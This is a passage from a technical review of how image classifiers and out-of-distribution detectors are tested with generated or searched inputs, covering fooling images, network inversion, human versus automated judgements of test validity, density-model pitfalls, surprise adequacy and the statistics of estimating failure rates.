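The search stops and counts as a success as soon as the classifier ranks the chosen class first, so a face labelled "airplane" with 30% confidence counts as much as one with 99%. Because a classifier without a detector must give every face one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, the average success rate across classes is 10% before the search begins. Hu and Pang made ten attempts per class, all with images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their search does not keep the image close to a typical face, and Friedman and Weiss's bird generator could reproduce sports cars, so a tester should inspect the steered images.

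The tests with detectors are more demanding because the network must assign the image to the chosen class and the detector must accept it as in-distribution. Hu and Pang set each detector to accept 95% of in-distribution images. On CIFAR-10, with access to the weights, the search succeeded in 13% to 56% of attempts against Outlier Exposure. It succeeded in 56% to 86% against ATOM, a detector that also trains on outliers altered to make the network classify them as in-distribution, even though ATOM had accepted fewer than 0.04% of ordinary OOD images. On traffic signs, with access only to the outputs, the search succeeded against ATOM in at most 2.6% of attempts.

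A low success rate may only mean that the search was poor. Against one classifier with Outlier Exposure, searches over cartoon faces succeeded in 13% of attempts with access to the weights and 63% without it. Access to the weights can't reduce the number of suitable images, so the searches that had it must have missed many. In a related test, changing only the optimiser raised the success rate from 27% to 49%.

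### Network inversion

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, train a generator without showing it any images. It receives random numbers and a class label, and produces an image for a classifier whose weights stay fixed. The classifier's response is the generator's only guide, so the generator learns an approximate inverse of the network under test, from answers back to inputs. Its loss is

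$$\alpha L_{\text{KL}} + \beta L_{\text{CE}} + \gamma L_{\text{cos}} + \delta L_{\text{ortho}}.$$

The first two terms, a Kullback–Leibler divergence and a cross-entropy, compare the classifier's output with the requested class. The other two encourage variety in the features of the generated images. In an earlier version, the generator received labels that spread the probability over several classes. Suhail and Sethi instead request one class with certainty, and they attribute the classifier's confidence to the divergence term. But for a target of 100% on class $t$, both of the first two terms equal $-\log p_t(x)$, so the second only adds weight to the first, and the confidence probably comes from the change of labels.

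Small classifiers trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 classified the resulting "counterfeits" with nearly perfect confidence. Suhail and Sethi show examples for every class, and these look unlike the training images. The paper doesn't report a success rate or a measure of distance from the training data, and nothing in the loss pushes the images away from that data.

A follow-up, *TIE* (Suhail, Afroz and Sethi, 2025), trains the classifier on inverted images. It gives the classifier an extra "garbage" class, which at first contains only random noise. After each epoch, the generator is trained against the current classifier, and generated images are moved into the garbage class if the classifier's uncertainty on them exceeds the mean on the training images plus a multiple of the standard deviation. This rule leaves out the confident counterfeits, which are the mistakes that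 the earlier paper exposed. There is some sign that the training helps anyway, since the inverted images came to look more like the real classes over the epochs. The paper reports an FPR95 of almost zero for networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and tested on other datasets.

Inversion doesn't require a generator. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) start from a random image and use a standard equation-solving method to find one that gives the desired output. They applied this to two vision transformers fine-tuned on MNIST, one of them 99.8% accurate. For every digit, they found a random-looking image that received at least 90% confidence.

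Their second method, for simpler networks, works backwards from the desired output one layer at a time. At each layer, it adds random changes that don't affect the layer's output. For example, if a layer turns 784 pixels into 100 numbers, the pixels can change in at least 684 independent directions without changing those numbers. In principle, infinitely many inputs can therefore produce the same output, including very strange ones. Strange inputs with confident labels could still be rare, just as a line across a square contains infinitely many points but a random point in the square almost never falls on it.

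### How common such inputs are without a search

All of these experiments support the claim that a search can find meaningless or unrelated inputs that get the chosen label. Most also show that the label can be highly confident, though Hu and Pang's success rates don't. None establishes how often unselected inputs get such labels. If one input in a million gets a confident label, a test on 1,000 random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of including one, but a good search might find one every time.

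SPOOF's 1,000 searches, one for each class, all begin from the same black image. The network's confidences in the 1,000 classes add up to 100%, so the average confidence in the target class starts at 0.1% and the searches produce the rest. Gupta and colleagues also ran searches from random noise, and conclude from their success that fooling images are abundant there. Their success shows only that a search can reach such images from noise. The same caution applies to a trained inversion generator, which turns new random numbers into counterfeits without further searching only because the search took place during its training.

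In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed an MNIST classifier 10,000 samples of random noise, generated without any search. The classifier gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those. For a CIFAR-10 classifier and 1,000 samples, the figures were 93.4% and 84.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues called the evolutionary search "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet.

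Their noise was extreme, however. Each number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, about two-thirds of these numbers fall outside the permitted range. The labels were also very uneven. About half of the CIFAR-10 errors were "frog", and none were "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". Finding noise that the network labels as an airplane required a search, but a single step towards that class worked in about a quarter of attempts.

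Hein and colleagues measured both effects on the same networks, using noise within the permitted range. They shuffled the pixels of training images or drew pixels at random, then blurred the result and stretched its contrast. Their search could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the changed images still looked like noise. They repeated the test on networks that had also trained on noise that the search had not changed, with a loss that penalised confidence. The table gives the average confidence.

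| Training data | Real test images | Noise | Searched noise | Noise, after noise training | Searched noise, after noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 10.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 98.5% |

Training on unsearched noise lowered the networks' confidence on such noise to the minimum possible, but on three of the four datasets a search still found noise that they classified with almost full confidence. Testing only on unsearched noise would have missed this failure. When the networks were trained on searched noise instead, their average confidence on searched noise was only 10.1% for SVHN, 11.2% for CIFAR-10 and 1.3% for CIFAR-100. For MNIST it was 16.2%, slightly higher than after training on unsearched noise. Hein and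 colleagues tested with the same kind of noise and the same limit on pixel changes as in training, so the protection may not extend to other searches.

Inputs generated without a search can even make a network less confident. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compared networks' outputs with the best single prediction for all inputs, which for ten equally common classes is 10% for each. On eight datasets, the outputs tended to move towards this prediction as the test data became easier to distinguish from the training data. The researchers found that OOD inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants added at each layer dominate the output. They name adversarial inputs as an exception.

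Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested mostly on familiar things in unfamiliar conditions, such as sketches or blurred photographs, so their finding may not apply to images that contain no known class. A network that becomes more cautious on unfamiliar inputs can also still be far too confident. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was less confident on noise than on real images, as Kang, Setlur and colleagues would predict, but its confidence on noise still averaged 82.5%.

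An engineer with a GAN trained on faces can examine the two effects separately. The engineer can run unsteered faces through the network to measure the share it labels confidently, then steer the low-confidence faces to see whether a search can raise the network's confidence. The share applies only to that source of images. Even for noise, the average confidence of an MNIST classifier was 91% in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment and 46% in that of Hein and colleagues, who used a different network and a different kind of noise.

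## Whether the generated inputs are what they are taken to be

A generated face is clearly not an airplane, but many generated images are harder to judge. An image meant as an anomaly may show a known class, and one meant to keep its class may no longer belong to it. Software testers also disagree about whether tests should include anomalous inputs.

### Tests from outside the data distribution

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) argue that a test input from outside the training distribution is invalid. Conventional programs check an input before processing it, so a square-root function can return an error for a negative number. A classifier has no such check and uses largely the same neurons to process a digit and a meaningless picture. It is trained to be accurate only on inputs like its training data. Dola and colleagues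 conclude that failures on other inputs have little value for testing the classifier's main task, and that developers waste time sorting through them.

To find out how common such inputs are, Dola and colleagues ran three test generators on four MNIST classifiers and four SVHN classifiers. DeepXplore changes the lighting or covers part of an image until several networks classify it differently. DLFuzz adds faint noise, and DeepConcolic computes changes that would activate additional neurons. The researchers then scored each test image by the probability that the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), trained on the same data, assigned to it. They set the threshold for this score where the VAE best separated MNIST digits from Fashion-MNIST clothing, or SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

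On average, 42% of the tests were invalid by this measure, including all of DeepConcolic's. The rate depended heavily on how the images were altered. For MNIST, over 90% of DeepXplore's tests were invalid when it covered one patch of the image, but under 1% were invalid when it blacked out small squares. The rate also depended on the model used to check validity. The VAE classified 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's tests as invalid for three of the MNIST classifiers and under 1% for the fourth, whereas PixelCNN++, the density model that Dai and colleagues used, classified all of them as invalid.

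Invalid tests can also make testing look more thorough than it is. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. In a classifier with 52 neurons, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons, 100 invalid ones activated 35, and the two sets together activated 42. Across all the networks, generators and four measures of coverage, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. However, a third of all the comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests to compare. Without them, the share is just under 60%.

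To get more valid tests, Dola and colleagues add the VAE's probability to DeepXplore's search objective and discard any test that scores below the threshold. From 200 starting images per dataset, this produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as DeepXplore alone on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. But they used the same VAE to guide the search and to decide which tests were valid, so the gain may be much smaller when people judge the tests.

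### Two requirements for one network

An engineer who wants to know whether a network abstains needs the images that this filter discards. The two positions are compatible because one concerns the accuracy of the network's answers and the other its ability to abstain. Dola and colleagues themselves propose a design that separates the two, with an OOD detector in front of the network $N$:

$$N_{\text{defensive}}(x) = \begin{cases} N(x) & \text{if the detector accepts } x, \\ \text{error} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

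They would test $N$ only on in-distribution inputs and the detector on a wider range. A greyscale picture of a cat, for example, is a good test of the detector but can't measure how well $N$ reads digits. If the network has no detector and must abstain by reporting low confidence, the engineer can still run both kinds of test, but should score them separately.

Deciding where one requirement ends and the other begins is harder. Dola and colleagues count an input as valid if it falls within the training distribution. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, instead call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's domain, however unrealistic it looks. If a network was trained only on sunny roads, an image of a rainy road is invalid by the first definition but valid by the second. The engineer has to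 settle the network's intended operating conditions before generating any tests, because they determine whether it should steer correctly in the rain or hand over control.

### What people recognise

Riccio and Tonella compared automated judgements of validity with human ones. They generated the inputs with DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, Dunn and colleagues' activation method, and DeepJanus, which turns a digit into a line drawing and moves its control points. Each generator made 100 misclassified images from the digit 5 for MNIST and for SVHN. All except DeepJanus also made 20 from pictures of pizza for ImageNet.

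Two automated validators judged the images: DAIV, which is Dola and colleagues' VAE method, and SelfOracle, which was designed for self-driving cars. SelfOracle also uses a VAE but needs no examples of anomalies. It rejects an image if its reconstruction error is above a threshold that only 0.01% of normal images should exceed. Two people from a pool of 220 also judged each image, and could answer that it showed no digit or no real object. The human figures below leave out images on which the two disagreed. The last column gives the share of valid images that kept their original class.

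| Dataset | Generator | Valid, DAIV | Valid, SelfOracle | Valid, people | Class kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST | Dunn's method | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
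| SVHN | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN | Dunn's method | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Dunn's method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, which DeepXplore and DLFuzz often alter. The validators rejected many of these images, although people could still read most of the digits. On SVHN, DeepJanus produced black-and-white outlines that look nothing like photographs, and the validators rejected almost all of them. On ImageNet, by contrast, the validators accepted every image, including some of SINVAD's that people saw as an incoherent patchwork, because the VAEs had learned to reconstruct almost any combination of small details. Doorenbos and colleagues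 found a similar bias towards low-level image statistics in detectors trained on generated outliers.

The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella describe as good. A validator that accepted everything would have agreed about 88% of the time, because people recognised most of the images. On MNIST, both assessors found 19 images unrecognisable, and both validators accepted all 19. DAIV rejected 138 of the MNIST images on which the assessors agreed, and people recognised every one. Dola and colleagues' 42% is therefore better understood as the share of tests that a VAE classifies as unlike the training data, and many of those tests may still have a right answer. An engineer who used DAIV to collect MNIST images for testing abstention would have collected many readable digits.

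The human judgements have limits too. On SVHN the assessors disagreed about roughly a quarter to a third of each generator's images, and leaving these out probably raises the share counted as valid. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, so it is odd that half of its valid house numbers appeared to change class. The photographs are small and often hard to read, so some may have been illegible before DLFuzz altered them. Ratings of the unaltered photographs would help to separate the effect of the noise from that of poor legibility in the originals.

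### The same search with different generators

Riccio and Tonella's generators differ in both how they search and how they make images, so an invalid image could be due to either. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* uses the same genetic algorithm with a VAE, a GAN and a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. The algorithm alters the generator's input code until the classifier errs or 250 rounds have passed, keeping each number in the code within the range seen in normal use. Two people from a pool of 364 judged each misclassified image.

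The table shows the results for the larger of two step sizes. Each entry gives the number of images, out of 100 generated, that led to a misclassification, the number of those that both assessors found valid, and the number of valid ones that kept their class.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
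| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

The diffusion model produced the most usable tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but the fewest on the digits, perhaps because it was originally trained on larger colour images. The paper's text reports that it produced up to 32 times as many class-preserving tests as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the table lists 37 for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, a ratio of about seven. The VAE's low totals on ImageNet are mostly due to poor starting images. The classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears, and the search discarded the rest.

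These percentages are not directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's, because here an image does not count as valid if the assessors disagreed about it. For the same reason, an engineer can't assume that every image not counted as valid is an anomaly. The diffusion model made 52 misclassified digits that did not count as valid, and an unknown share of them were images that only one of the two assessors could read.

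Larger steps did not always make the images less recognisable. For CIFAR-10, the share of valid images fell from 53% to 31% with the VAE but rose slightly, from 60% to 62%, with the diffusion model. The researchers suggest that the class label or prompt keeps the image in its class, and that the limits on the code prevent extreme results. Their preliminary experiments indicated that these limits were essential for valid images. Larger steps alone may only produce different members of the known classes, so an engineer who wants images of no known class could try removing the limits.

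Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, show that a count of failures can be badly misleading. They compared SINVAD with three tools that alter existing images, using ten groups of 100 correctly classified images per dataset. On ImageNet, SINVAD had a perfect detection rate: it produced a misclassified version of every starting image. But its VAE could not handle the larger images, and some of its outputs were plain black. A classifier with 1,000 classes will rarely give a black image the same class as the original, so the perfect score is weak evidence of faults in the classifier. In Riccio and Tonella's study, SINVAD used BigGAN instead of a VAE for ImageNet, and people recognised 60% of the images on which they agreed.

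Mzoughi and colleagues measured naturalness with LPIPS, the distance between the features of two images, and found that the tools that caused more errors tended to make less natural images. This pattern did not hold on MNIST, where the tool AdvGAN had both the highest detection rate (99.1%) and the lowest LPIPS distance (0.12). LPIPS measures how much an image has changed rather than how natural it looks, so two ordinary photographs of different pizzas would be far apart even though both look natural.

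### Anomalies that turn out to be normal

On SVHN, people recognised 90% of SINVAD's images as house numbers but read only 9% of those as the original digit. The search had mostly turned one known class into another. An engineer who assumed these images were anomalous because they differed from their starting images would mark the network wrong for correctly reading the new digit.

In training, Zheng and colleagues' ATOL can tolerate generated "anomalous" images that show a normal class, such as horses. It labels generated images "normal" or "anomalous" by where their random inputs come from, and these labels do not contradict each other as long as the two groups contain different images. In a test, someone has to find the mislabeled images and remove them.

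An engineer can show people a list of ten classes and keep only the images they assign to none of them, but nobody can check all 1,000 ImageNet classes for every image. Riccio and Tonella offered people four answers: the original class, the class the network predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object. The third answer shows that the network was wrong, but the object might still belong to one of the other 998 classes. The 2024 benchmark also offered the eight classes that its classifier predicted most often, which leaves fewer classes unchecked. To confirm that an object belongs to none of the classes, the engineer still needs someone to identify it and check the list.

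### Inputs that belong to two classes

Some images have more than one correct label. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an input $x$ as truly ambiguous if $P(c \mid x) > 0$ for more than one class $c$. This probability describes the task, not any network's prediction. A poorly trained network may place a clear 7 on its decision boundary, so an image on that boundary need not be ambiguous.

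They illustrate the difference with a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If the picture shows an implant that the training data lacked, a human expert may still be able to read it, so the system should ask one. If the picture is of a familiar kind but doesn't contain enough information, the expert can't do better, and a probability is the most useful answer. If the picture is not an ultrasound image, the system should refuse to make a prediction.

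Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous images. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 MNIST test digits on which a classifier's output was most spread out, and judged only 18 of them possibly ambiguous. To make more, they built a generator called AmbiGuess, which works in three steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on just two classes, such as 0 and 7, with an extra network that pushes the codes of each class into its own cluster. With all ten digits, the path from 0 to 7 might pass through the codes for 4.
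2. Draw codes from the gap between the clusters, favouring places where a small change in the code makes a large change in the image, which gives more variety.
3. Use the extra network to estimate the probability of each class. For test images, keep those where the two probabilities differ by no more than 0.25.

Weiss and colleagues tested the images on classifiers trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits. The top choice matched the given label for only 53% of new ambiguous digits, but one of the top two choices matched it for 98%, and the top two were exactly the intended pair for 95%. Classifiers trained only on ordinary digits picked the intended pair for 32%, and the equivalent figure for Fashion-MNIST was 14%. The researchers expected these classifiers to do worse because the ambiguous images are also OOD for them.

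Most networks have trained only on ordinary data, so an image can be both ambiguous and anomalous for them. If a network has low confidence on a shape between 0 and 7, the engineer can't tell whether the ambiguity or the unfamiliar shape caused it. Checking the top two classes helps, since a network that splits its confidence between 0 and 7 has probably recognised both. The labels are also estimates. Weiss and colleagues inspected the images themselves and tested them with classifiers, but these checks are weaker evidence of ambiguity than a panel of people choosing different digits would be.

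The mix of ambiguous digits and meaningless images in an anomaly set can also change how detectors rank. Weiss and colleagues compared 16 methods of flagging doubtful inputs and found that those best at detecting ambiguity were worse at detecting invalid, OOD and adversarial inputs, and vice versa.

### Why a density model can't decide

An OOD input is one that the data source rarely or never produces. A density model may not identify such inputs correctly, because density is probability per unit of volume. A region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is small enough.

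Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, its log density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2.$$

The squared length of an ordinary image is close to 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. A second source with a standard deviation of 0.5 produces images with a squared length of about 768. Their log density under the first source is about 1,152 higher than that of ordinary images, although the first source practically never produces anything like them. A filter that rejects images with low density would accept all of them. The equivalent in photographs would be images with unusually low contrast.

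Also rejecting densities that are too high would catch this source but miss some others. If half the numbers have a variance of 0.25 and the other half 1.75, the squared length again averages 3,072, so the densities look normal. Both failures occur even though the density model is exactly right.

The ranking also depends on how the computer stores the image. If a pixel's brightness $x$ runs from 0 to 1 with density $2x$, a value of 0.9 has nine times the density of 0.1. If the computer stores $y = x^2$ instead, the density of $y$ is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The images are the same and occur as often as before, but every brightness now has the same density.

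Real models also have this problem. Dola and colleagues note that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher densities to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, and Friedman and Weiss cite the same failure in many kinds of generative model. Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN because models trained on those datasets did not have this fault, so their results are little guide to how the filter would work for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Dola and colleagues mention likelihood ratios as one attempted solution, in which one model's density is divided by another's so that features common to most images cancel out.

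Zhang, Keung and colleagues, in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), later compared a density model with other validators, using human judgements as the standard. Besides DAIV and PixelCNN++, they tested two validators that measure distances between features. DeepKNN uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image, and DeepSVDD the distance to the centre of a sphere that encloses the training images. They generated 500 MNIST images and 500 driving scenes with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and SINVAD. Volunteers decided whether each digit was recognisable and whether each scene could occur in real driving. Added up over all the generators, their counts give the following rejection rates:

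| Validator | Invalid digits rejected | Valid digits rejected | Invalid scenes rejected | Valid scenes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 12% | 42% | 0% | 20% |
| PixelCNN++ | 63% | 54% | 60% | 38% |
| DeepSVDD | 11% | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| DeepKNN | 47% | 23% | 14% | 8% |

PixelCNN++ caught the most invalid images but rejected valid digits almost as often. It rejected every image from DLFuzz, although people accepted 92% of the digits and all the scenes. Its one clear success was on SINVAD's driving scenes. People rejected all 100 because they were too blurred, and PixelCNN++ rejected 75, while no other validator rejected more than two. DAIV and DeepSVDD rejected valid digits more often than invalid ones.

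Zhang, Keung and colleagues recommend the distance-based validators, which had the highest average accuracy, 72% for DeepKNN on digits and 77% for DeepSVDD on driving scenes. But accepting every image would have been correct for 84% of the digits and 75% of the scenes. They also added validators to the search objectives of DeepXplore and DLFuzz, much as Dola and colleagues had done. When people judged the results, the share of valid images rose by 10 percentage points in one case and by no more than 3 in the others, far less than the 5.6-fold increase that Dola and colleagues had measured with their VAE on MNIST.

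DeepKNN separated valid from invalid digits better than the other three, so an engineer could use its distances to decide which images people should inspect first. People would still need to inspect some of the images it accepts, because at the threshold used here it accepted about half of the unrecognisable digits.

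## Measuring how a network responds

Before generating inputs, the engineer has to define what the network should do with them precisely enough for a script to check. For a classifier without a detector, the requirement might be that at most 1% of images showing no known class receive a confidence above 0.9. If the network has a detector, the requirement limits the share of such images that the detector accepts. A steering network needs a requirement on how the whole car behaves, such as handing control to the driver before leaving the lane, because one bad steering angle may do no harm.

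The threshold can follow from the cost of a mistake. Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained some networks to predict the reward for each possible decision, which was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. If the network's preferred class is right with probability $p$, answering earns

$$p - 4(1-p)$$

on average, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds 0.8. Softmax confidence can replace $p$ in this rule only if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and that may not hold outside the operating conditions.

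With these rewards and ten equally common classes, guessing any one class earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant decision is to abstain. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that networks drift towards the best constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs, so a network trained on these rewards should abstain on them. An ordinary classifier just becomes less confident, which helps only if another part of the system checks its confidence.

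### Inputs at several distances

Testing at one distance from the training data can't show whether the network becomes more or less cautious farther out. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives a reason to expect errors far from the data. In its example, a small ReLU network approximates $x^2$ between −3 and 3 with a chain of straight segments. More training points improve the placement of the segments but add hardly any new ones. There is no training data beyond 3 to make the network bend again, so the last segment continues forever. If that segment is tangent to the curve at 3, the network outputs 51 at $x = 10$, where the right answer is 100.

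This is compatible with the drift towards cautious predictions on real images, because the limits on pixel values stop an image from moving endlessly in one direction. A particular network's response could still fall with distance, level off or rise again, so the engineer has to measure it at several distances.

Many of the generators described earlier have a setting that moves their images away from the data, such as the variance in Dream-OOD or the starting step in unmasked guidance. This setting is a poor measure of distance from the data, because doubling it need not double the change in the image. To measure distance separately, Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell the training data from a test set and averaged the probability it assigned to "test set" over the test inputs. This OOD score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates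 them perfectly. They plotted how far the network's outputs were from the best constant prediction against this score, with one point for each dataset.

The score has two weaknesses for generated inputs. It can't exceed 1, so images of foxes and static may both reach the maximum when the training data are dogs. The small classifier may also detect traces of the generator and so give normal generated images scores close to 1. Comparing the anomalies with normal images from the same generator, instead of the training data, should reduce the second problem.

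### Surprise without the training data

Surprise adequacy measures each input's distance from the training data separately. The engineer records the outputs of one of the network's layers for all the training images and estimates how densely those outputs are packed around any point. The surprise of a new input is the negative logarithm of the density at its layer outputs. This method requires the training data, which an engineer testing someone else's network may not have.

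*DANDI* (Kim and Yoo, 2025) replaces the training data with images from Stable Diffusion. It prompts the model with "A real image of" followed by the class name, shrinks the images if necessary and computes surprise relative to them. The diffusion model is a surrogate for the training data, but here the engineer wants it to be as faithful as possible. The images serve only as a reference, so the network is neither trained nor tested on them.

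The generated reference ranked real photographs in much the same order as the training data did. The average rank correlation was 0.88 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 0.85 over 15 ImageNet classes, where 1 means an identical order. The lowest value was 0.71, for frogs. Trucks had 0.78, partly because CIFAR-10 leaves out pickup trucks, which the generator may have included. Asking the generator for "a big truck" raised this to 0.82. The surprise values often covered different ranges, so engineers can't reuse a threshold set with one reference for the other.

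Kim and Yoo also checked whether the most surprising photographs reveal damage to a network. They added random noise to the weights of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, and looked for a reliable difference in performance between the original and the damaged copy. With 30 photographs per class, those chosen using the generated reference revealed the damage in 12 of 15 classes, and those chosen using the training data revealed it in 11. Both references therefore work about equally well for choosing test inputs. But all the photographs in these experiments showed known classes, and the agreement might be weaker for anomalies.

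Surprise is risky as the distance axis of a plot because it is computed from the layer outputs of the network under test. If the network misclassifies an anomaly as a horse, the anomaly may produce nearly the same layer outputs as a horse and get a low surprise value. Some of the worst failures would then appear among the normal inputs. Using layer outputs from a different network makes this less likely, though both networks can misclassify the same input.

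### Normal images from a faithful generator

The test also needs control images from the unaltered generator, like those suggested earlier for diffusion models. The engineer runs real normal images, generated normal images and generated anomalies through the network.

Suppose the network abstains on 5% of the real images, 25% of the generated normal images and 60% of the anomalies. Of the 55-point increase from real images to anomalies, the generator seems to account for 20 points and the anomalous content for the other 35. This subtraction assumes that the generator's traces affect both generated groups equally. If the network had abstained on 58% of the generated normal images, almost all of the increase would be due to the generator, and the network might answer confidently on a camera image of a real anomaly.

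Kim and Yoo report a comparison close to this control. They ran their generated images through the classifiers to check that the images were usable as a reference:

| Classes | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, food | 79.1% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, animals | 91.6% | 99.1% |
| ImageNet, everyday items | 74.2% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 82.6% |

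The classifiers did better on the generated images in every group. Simple prompts probably produce clear, typical pictures of the object, which are easier to classify than many real photographs. Traces left by the generator could still have made classification harder, but the easier content would have hidden the effect. The control suggested for SONA would match the difficulty of real photographs more closely because it starts from them.

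The engineer can then plot the failure rate against distance, with the two normal groups at the left end and a 95% interval around each point. The intervals are wide for small samples. With 200 inputs at one distance and a failure rate of 12%, the interval runs from about 8% to 17%, so a change of a few percentage points between neighbouring distances may be due to chance.

### A worked failure rate

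Suppose the engineer generates 1,000 supposed anomalies at one distance, and 120 of them receive a confidence above 0.9. The observed failure rate is 12%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{1000}} \approx 0.0103.$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 14%.

This interval accounts for sampling error but not for mislabelled inputs, which are common in generated sets. Suppose people inspect all 1,000 images and find that 300 of them show a known class. If these normal images account for 110 of the 120 confident answers, only 10 of the 700 true anomalies received one. The failure rate falls to 1.4%, with an interval of about 0.7% to 2.6%. The two intervals don't overlap, so collecting more images without inspecting them would only have narrowed the first interval around a wrong figure.

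The engineer can estimate the failure rate by inspecting 320 of the 1,000 images: all 120 confident cases, because mistakes there matter most, and a random 200 of the remaining 880. About 43 of the 200 should turn out to be normal, which gives an estimate of about 700 anomalies in total, give or take 50. The estimated failure rate is then between about 1.3% and 1.5%, before allowing for chance variation in the number of failures. Inspecting only the confident cases would find the 10 failures but leave the number of true anomalies unknown, and dividing by all 1,000 images would make the rate too low.

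Inspection errors still affect the rate. If inspectors mistake three of the 110 confident normal images for anomalies, it rises from 1.4% to 1.8%, so a second opinion on those 120 images is worthwhile.

In this example, the network was confident on 110 of the 300 normal images in the control group, or 37%. If it is confident on 90% of real photographs, then either the generated images are unusual members of their classes or artifacts from the generator lower its confidence. If artifacts are the cause, they may also lower its confidence on generated anomalies, in which case 1.4% is too optimistic for real ones.

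A test with no failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This is 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 inputs without a failure. Only true anomalies count as trials, so if 300 of the 1,000 inputs are normal, the limit rises to about 0.43%.

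These figures apply only to the generator that supplied the inputs, at the settings used. They also assume that the inputs are independent, and a thousand variations on ten source photographs provide much less information than a thousand unrelated images. Inputs that a search selected because they fooled the network can't be used to estimate a failure rate, as the evolved patterns showed.

### The frontier of behaviours

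Riccio and Tonella built the DeepJanus generator to find how far an input can change before the network fails, which an average over many inputs doesn't show. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) describes the generator and defines the frontier of behaviours as a set of pairs of similar inputs, where the network handles one member of each pair correctly and fails on the other. Riccio and Tonella consider the network adequate if people can't recognise the failing inputs either, but failing inputs that people can still recognise point to faults.

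DeepJanus changes both digits and roads by moving their control points, so it needs no trained generator. For each input, it computes a number that is positive if the network behaves correctly and negative if it fails. For a digit, the number is the confidence in the right class minus the highest confidence in any other. For a road, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre. The product of the numbers for a pair of inputs is negative exactly when the pair straddles the frontier, with the network behaving correctly on one input and failing on the other, so the search tries to lower the product until it is negative.

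A second objective controls the quality of the pairs. For a pair with members $m_1$ and $m_2$, the search maximises

$$\text{distance to the nearest stored pair} - k\,\mathrm{dist}(m_1, m_2).$$

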